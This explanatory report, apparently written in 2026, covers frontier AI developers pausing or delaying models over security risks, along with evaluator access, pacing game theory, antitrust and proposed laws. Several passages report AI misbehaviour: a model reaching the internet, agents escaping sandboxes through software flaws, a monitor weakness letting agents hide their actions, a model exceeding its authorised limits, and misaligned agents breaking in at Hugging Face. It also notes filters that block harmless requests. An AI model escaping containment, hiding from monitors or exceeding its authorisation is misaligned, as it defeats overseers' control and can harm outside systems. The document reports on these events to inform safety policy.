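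Anthropic ended the wait in June by releasing Fable 5, a version with added filters for hacking, biology and the development of frontier models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the filters interrupt about 5% of ordinary requests, many of them harmless, and that customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. So Anthropic did build safeguards during the delay, though complaints from harmless users don't show how well the filters stop a skilled attacker.

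Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for a lack of computing power. Computing power seems to have been scarce, since Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic might drop Fable 5 from its subscription plans if demand was too high. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, believed Anthropic's account of the danger, because the company had publicly demonstrated many flaws and the largest security and technology firms were working with it. Danger and scarce computing power may both have been reasons to hold the model back, and a company that cannot serve a model to everyone gives up less by withholding it.

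The restriction also leaked. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's summer pause affected research as well as products. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume.

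OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Staff used the time to attack their own research environments in search of weaknesses and to monitor more of what the models did. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs gave OpenAI more evidence of how its models behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

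Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's delay of Astra might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. This is true only of slowing a model's development, since Anthropic had already delayed the release of Mythos for the same reason.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Its share prospectus later linked this pause to failures during cybersecurity tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Customers and competitors who read Anthropic's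 reply on 19 August could not have known whether the pause had already begun.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It stopped RL training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Several succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software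 and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it restarted training.

This delay limited internal use more than any other in the table, and it was also the shortest. The two longest, for GPT-4 and Mythos, restricted only public access. So far, developers have been much more willing to keep a powerful model from customers for months than to stop using it themselves.

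On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests worked as intended, revealing a fault while OpenAI could still withhold the model.

### The training run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic disclosed its delay twice. In its share prospectus on 26 October, it told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, to protect the model's weights and its intellectual property from theft. It listed this among the risks to its business. The training run had not begun, so NDTV's headline was wrong to say that Anthropic had halted training.

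On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei described the delay again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that Anthropic had moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment as well as security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. If so, this is the only time in 2026 that a developer postponed training a model before anything had gone wrong with it.

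The Japanese news site Mynavi News describes how Anthropic is using the time. In recent months the company has moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. It is moving more than 100 others. It has begun requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. It is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data.

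Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own where it can, to give attackers fewer ways in. Amodei said Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software, fell the same day.

The staff transfers may matter more than the six-week delay. They take people away from work that makes models more capable, so Anthropic is less likely to recover the lost time through better training methods. But smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic could move people back in January.

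Amodei promised to postpone the run again if security and safety have not improved enough by then. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Unlike the training delay, this pause has no set end date.

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to. If that is right, and the delay set the company back six full weeks in a year, its average pace for that year would fall to about 1.7 times the old one, offsetting roughly a quarter of the speed-up. The real effect is probably less, because smaller research projects continue during the delay.

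### How an outsider could check a delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Outsiders also won't see when pretraining starts. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose training code was not ready, could present the delay as caution, and readers of its press release could not tell the difference.

The prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic moved the date. A company can face legal action for making false statements to investors, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But a prospectus is meant to warn investors that they might lose money. It doesn't show that the run would otherwise have been ready in November, or that staff are spending the extra weeks on useful safety work.

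Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic kept releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had already trained these models, so releasing them doesn't contradict the delay, but it does mean that customers have hardly noticed the delay yet. The delay will hurt Anthropic most when its next model arrives late, some time in 2027.

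The newsletter's suspicion about timing is weaker. It notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 tended to come close to a product launch or financing event, though it admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launched so many models that year that almost any date would have been close to a launch.

A developer could make its next delay easier to check, without publishing its plans, by giving an outside evaluator its training timetable in advance and reporting each change with the reason. The evaluator could then see whether the chips, data and code were ready on the original date, and what the computing clusters were used for instead. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this would need fuller access than embedded evaluators have so far received.

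### What the delays cost and whether rivals used them

OpenAI says that its new security standards imposed great cost and delays on frontier research. Some of that cost is permanent, because the company estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. OpenAI has not said how much either pause cost.

Releasing a model late can cost Anthropic revenue. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Suppose a new model sells well for six months, until a rival releases a better one. Releasing the model six weeks late would shorten that period by nearly a quarter if the rival were on time, but by much less if the rival were late too.

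The company has told investors that it depends on this pace. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, quoted by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. In the public version, it acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the public version that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. The postponed run is a small exception to this.

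Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November despite the delay, WPXI reported. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares when the index company MSCI added them to its global indexes that day.

There is little sign that rivals gained much from these delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, but it must have prepared that release earlier. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last one led a ranking of coding agents. Google must also have started work on these models before Anthropic disclosed its delay, so the releases do not show that Google sped up in response.

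OpenAI's pauses didn't clearly send customers to Anthropic either. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, when both pauses took place, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI then, partly because OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A two-week pause is probably too short to show up in sales when so much else affects them, so this evidence doesn't show whether a developer could wait six months without losing its place.

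### Whether the time made the systems safer

No developer has published a direct test of what a pause changed, such as the results of the same attacks on its systems before and after. Astra refused many more forbidden cyber requests than its predecessor, but the two models also differ in other ways, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the August pause.

OpenAI spent that two-week pause in the summer securing its research environments, but two weeks were not enough to find a configuration error that let one of its models break out in September. The work may still have prevented a worse incident, and OpenAI said that it contained the September one.

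The evidence for the September pause is better because OpenAI described what it found. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Programmers had fixed the cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's maintainers released updates and published a record of it. The pause also made some computers outside OpenAI safer, and anyone can check the fix.

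Outsiders cannot check most of the others. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified this.

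Anthropic's delay is still running, so it has no results yet. It has published one figure that could serve as a baseline. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. If Anthropic also published the share for a week in December, outsiders could at least see whether the delay had moved computing power, as well as staff, to safety work.

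## Can competing companies slow down together?

A company that delays by itself has to guess what its rivals will do. If the leading companies all slowed down, each could do more safety work without falling behind the others. A joint slowdown is unlikely in the one-off race models described earlier, because each firm decides once and cannot respond to the others. Real developers, however, watch one another for years and can change speed at any time.

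### A race in which firms can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms of this kind in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, less than 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and in most versions the risk grows as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

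In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Two tied firms race if they are below the threshold and stay level with it once they reach it. If they are a little above it, both wait. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because the wait would be long and the danger would continue throughout.

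Suppose that each month a firm at full speed gains one point of capability and the threshold rises by half a point. The leader starts at 22 points, two above the threshold, and doesn't want to go any further above it.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Safety threshold | Leader if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| 6 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 28 |
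| 12 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 34 |

The leader pauses for four months, then moves at half speed, giving up its five-month lead. The follower catches up in month 6 and slows down too. After a year both are exactly at the threshold, whereas a leader that kept racing would be eight points above it.

A firm may slow down purely for profit. In the model, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Suppose the risk above the threshold is a constant λ. Pacing is better for both firms if λ is greater than the growth they give up, (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower, pacing cannot last, because either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

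Racing can remain stable at higher risks than this. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it slows down. The leader will therefore slow down alone only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the risk of racing is equivalent to a constant 0.9, which lies between them. Relative to its current profits, each firm expects 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But if a slightly stronger firm slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then races too, it expects only 0.340. So the firms may settle on either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the coordination game in Tan's model.

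Above the upper limit, permanent racing is no longer stable. Until the follower overtakes the leader, the danger depends only on the leader's capability, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't protect a firm in this way, because the firm expects its rival to deploy anyway.

"Low risk" here means low compared with the profits from going faster. The firms count only their own losses, so they treat the end of humanity as no worse than bankruptcy. Both firms could therefore keep racing at a level of risk that is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses too.

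Faster safety research also helps, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the risk stays at a constant 0.9, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer stable. But in versions where the risk starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however fast safety research goes.

Whether the firms slow down also depends on when they start to cooperate. With g = 0.5 and a constant risk of 0.9, the formulas imply that tied firms above the threshold will wait only if the wait is shorter than the time racing would take to raise their profits by about 13%. If the threshold is further behind them than that, both prefer to keep racing.

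### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Firms can help sustain pacing by each threatening to race from then on if the other breaks away. The threat works only if a firm notices that its rival has broken away. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds.

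With the same numbers, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is shorter than the time two racing firms would take to raise their profits by about 84%. If the risk is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the figure is about 9%, so even brief secrecy can undo the cooperation when the danger is moderate. When the risk is above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody were watching.

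Anthropic's three unreleased models show that the delay is real. In the two-firm model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but in reality nobody does. The model also leaves out a third firm, which could race past the other two while they waited. It shows that profit-seeking firms could slow down together without a government's help, but not that today's firms are in a position to do it.

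### The call to pace the frontier

"Pacing the frontier" was already the title of an open letter when Amodei used the phrase in September 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask companies to slow down. This request is modest, but it makes sense if companies cannot yet see how fast their rivals are moving.

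Amodei went further and asked for the slowdown itself. He worried about both the speed-up from AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer lets evaluators work inside the company to check whether it follows its stated safety practices, as some bank supervisors do at the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. He said the steps need not happen strictly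 in order, and he hoped they would gain the extra year or two discussed earlier.

The Indian Express reports that Amodei also wanted companies to begin setting standards before any law required it, because legislation is slow. Altman replied that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

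Musk's version could make cooperation harder. If companies continue their research at full speed and only delay releases, their rivals will know even less about what they have. None of the reported replies included a speed, a date or a limit. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

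### How much the evaluators may see

Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that companies have begun. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the break-in is good evidence for its argument.

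Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's design. METR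 may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removals. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

These terms are good as written, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment. METR started that work in August, before Anthropic announced the new access, so older terms may have applied. Later reports will show whether the public learns more than it did from that assessment.

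OpenAI has offered less. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced agreements with four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

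None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

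Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to fulfil the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention the pledge.

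Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one team of six, though that depends on how it uses its right to redact, and OpenAI has partly kept its promise. Neither arrangement yet meets the requirements of Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and monitoring, so rivals may learn little from their reports about how fast OpenAI's capabilities are growing. METR measured Anthropic's pace, but so slowly that if Anthropic had broken a slowdown agreement in August, its rivals might not have known until November.

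### The testing agreement that lapsed

Rivals could also test one another's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot of this in 2025, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of joint safety testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies later negotiated an agreement to test each other's models and drew up contracts, but then abandoned it, and that nobody has publicly explained why. This is an investment article that relies on a podcast's summary of the original reporting.

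Ehsan suggests some possible reasons. Each company would have shown its main competitor where its model was weak, and the competitor could have used the model's answers to train its own. The companies would also have risked lawsuits. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. The scheme would be effective because of this liability, but the liability also gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joining.

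These are guesses. Secrecy could be overcome in 2025, though the companies had less to hide then. If liability was the problem, requiring every developer to take part would help, because no company would be at a disadvantage for joining first. An independent tester could also do much of the work without revealing one company's weaknesses to another.

### A common yardstick

Even companies that trust each other need a way to tell who is ahead and when to stop. In November OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds on models' perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ", and using other tests as support.

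A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the token that actually came i-th a probability of pᵢ, its perplexity on that text is:

exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

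Perplexity may track capability because good prediction takes knowledge. For example, understanding the mathematics in a proof or the purpose of a computer program helps a model predict the next line. Perplexity also has a practical advantage over an exam, because it can usually keep falling after several models answer nearly every exam question correctly and their scores become too similar to distinguish them.

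However, perplexity leaves a large gap as a measure, because RL can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could stop pretraining and put its computing power into RL instead, and the other tests would have to detect the resulting gains.

A company could also manipulate its score. To seem less capable, it could make the model's predictions less confident. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 80%, its perplexity is 1.25. If the company flattens the predictions so that this probability falls to 50%, perplexity rises to 2, although the model still ranks the same token first. A company that wanted to impress investors would instead train on the test text. A model with a perplexity of 8 on new text would score about 6.5 if it had perfectly memorised a tenth of the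 test.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 4,096. The one that divides it into 12 tokens has a perplexity of 2, and the one that divides it into 6 has a perplexity of 4. Testers can correct for this by calculating the score per character. They can prevent much of the cheating by running the unaltered model on recent, secret text. But the yardstick also depends on companies giving outside testers access to unreleased models.

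OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. It thinks the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. This follows from its complaint that more capable models are harder to monitor. It makes sense to start there, because much of the other evidence depends on monitoring. For example, a good test result means little if nobody can tell whether the model recognised the test.

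OpenAI did not propose a perplexity value for the first threshold or say how monitorable a model must be to pass it, so a company can support the proposal without knowing whether it would ever have to stop. OpenAI also acknowledged that applying the standards would take some judgement.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law may forbid the most useful kind of agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit output, because customers then usually pay more or get less. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks similar, since customers would wait longer for better products.

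Four consumers made this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action filed on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

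The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

Much of the case depends on whether the companies needed permission to cooperate. Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs point out that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies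 to cooperate. They argue that Amodei's remark shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Executives can say they favour pacing without promising each other to slow down, and the companies delayed different things at different times, for their own reasons. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms private contacts, but the companies could have been discussing security without agreeing on a pace.

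If plaintiffs can prove that the companies made an agreement, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could reply that they want to prevent a disaster rather than protect their fees, but they would still be asking a court to weigh that disaster against competition.

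No reported ruling has settled these questions. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that a federal judge in California had refused to separate SpaceXAI from a proposed class action that matches this one. That decision is procedural and does not show who is likely to win.

Felstead argues that even a baseless fear of antitrust action can stop companies from cooperating on safety. Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines in which they recognised the benefits of some collaborations between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked for guidance on what AI companies may do together. Felstead proposes new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

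He identifies four legal concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. Companies take the least legal risk when they tell each other about safety incidents or publish alignment methods, as long as they leave out prices and release plans. Joint tests and shared technical standards are somewhat riskier, because the companies may learn each other's secrets or set standards that keep smaller firms out. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold would gain the most time, but it carries the most legal risk because it directly limits what the companies produce.

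Companies might be able to slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down because it can see what the other is doing and expects it to respond. American law generally allows a company to take its rivals' behaviour into account when making its own decisions. If independent evaluators published every company's progress, the leader could slow down on its own and watch whether the others followed. But a company that publicly offered to slow down if its rivals did the same would again be making the kind of statement the *Buist* plaintiffs rely on.

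## What could laws and agreements between states add?

A law can bind companies that would rather not slow down, including those that would break a voluntary promise or never make one. If it imposes the same delay on all of them, no company falls behind the others by obeying. It can also ease the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to obey a law have not agreed with one another to do so. In the example from Tan's model, a firm should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 27%. A well-enforced law could raise that chance close to 100%, though only for rivals in the same country.

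Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in his November essay. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new model or using it internally, submit it to tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit their speed by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, and by allowing models to be blocked if their capabilities have outrun their safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also wants companies to remain liable for harm and states to remain free to pass stricter rules.

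### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Each model helps its developer build the next, and this loop is already having some effect. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest advance to self-improvement.

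A waiting period interrupts the AI automation loop just after training. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, only for models that advance the frontier. The company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend this. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

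The rule exempts work on alignment, safety and security, which may be its best feature. A safety team cannot catch up if AI speeds up capability research as much as safety research, but during the wait the safety team can use a stronger model than the capability team can.

If each generation of models takes four months, or about 122 days, stopping all capability research for a 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 60%, to 197 days. In practice, staff would keep working with the previous model during the wait. If they worked at a fraction f of the speed the new model would allow, a wait of W days would add only (1 − f)·W days to the cycle.

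| Wait | Added if capability research stops | Added if it continues at half speed | Added if it continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 49% | 25% | 10% |
| 75 days | 61% | 31% | 12% |
| 90 days | 74% | 37% | 15% |

The last column is probably closest to the present. METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. If so, staff with no AI help would still work at nearly 60% of full speed, and staff with the previous model would presumably work faster than that.

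The wait slows development only a little while people still do much of the research, but slows it more as AI does more of the work and each generation takes less time. Suppose AI could do nearly all of the research and finish a generation in 20 days. Without a wait, a developer could complete 18 generations in a year. With a 14-day wait it could complete about 11, and with a 75-day wait fewer than four.

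A developer could get around the rule by using an unfinished version of a model before training officially ends, or by advancing in steps too small to count. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability research. An embedded evaluator with access to records of internal use could check some of this, but many tasks serve both safety and capability research.

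Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the trial is far too short. He calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. By the same calculation, Amodei's legal minimum would gain 12 to 18 months, near the low end of the "extra year or two" he hopes for. But both figures hold only if nobody makes progress during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay as much as it can, whatever its rivals do.

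### Blocking models that lack matching safeguards

Amodei's other proposed speed limit is more selective than a waiting period, which slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones. An agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety and security. This resembles the companies' if-then commitments, except that a company could no longer change the rule or judge its own compliance. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power but does not propose specific levels.

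Until a developer trains a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. To block training, a regulator would have to forecast those abilities or interrupt the run to test the model. A regulator who used the companies' own tests would also miss whatever those tests miss.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argue that regulating models one by one is bound to fail for this reason. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A regulator could reduce this danger by demanding a safety case, but while the science is so immature, a strict regulator might have to refuse nearly every advanced model.

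Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would accept that outcome. Their bill, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A general ban leaves fewer decisions to officials, but someone would still have to judge which models were covered.

### A limit on yearly growth

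In its May 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international body backing the agreement. Lotz reports that in November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits concern how capable AI may become more than how fast it gets there.

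The simplest law or agreement would limit computing power, because chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, they will be 100 times as large in a little over three years. If the law allowed them only to double every 18 months, the same growth would take ten years.

Better methods would undo much of the limit's effect. If they make each chip three times as useful every year, the same hundredfold gain takes just under two years without the limit and about three years with it. If AI assistants raised that yearly gain from threefold to eightfold, developers would advance slightly faster under the limit than they do now without it. This is a practical concern because METR found that computing power did not explain Anthropic's speed-up.

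A limit on capability itself would also cover gains from better methods, but it needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate, and perplexity is not yet good enough. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so lawmakers who suddenly want to slow AI down may choose a flawed mechanism.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

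A rule that binds every company removes the competitive pressure to hurry, but companies also hurry for other reasons. Gan tries to separate these reasons with a model of three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up.

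Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if it cuts the hazard by 8.3%. That figure is made up of 7.5% from the contest for the prize, 0.5% because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research adds for everyone, and 0.25% from a preference for earlier profits. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the three laboratories would accept a month for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize in any case and the rule includes the danger to all three.

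| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
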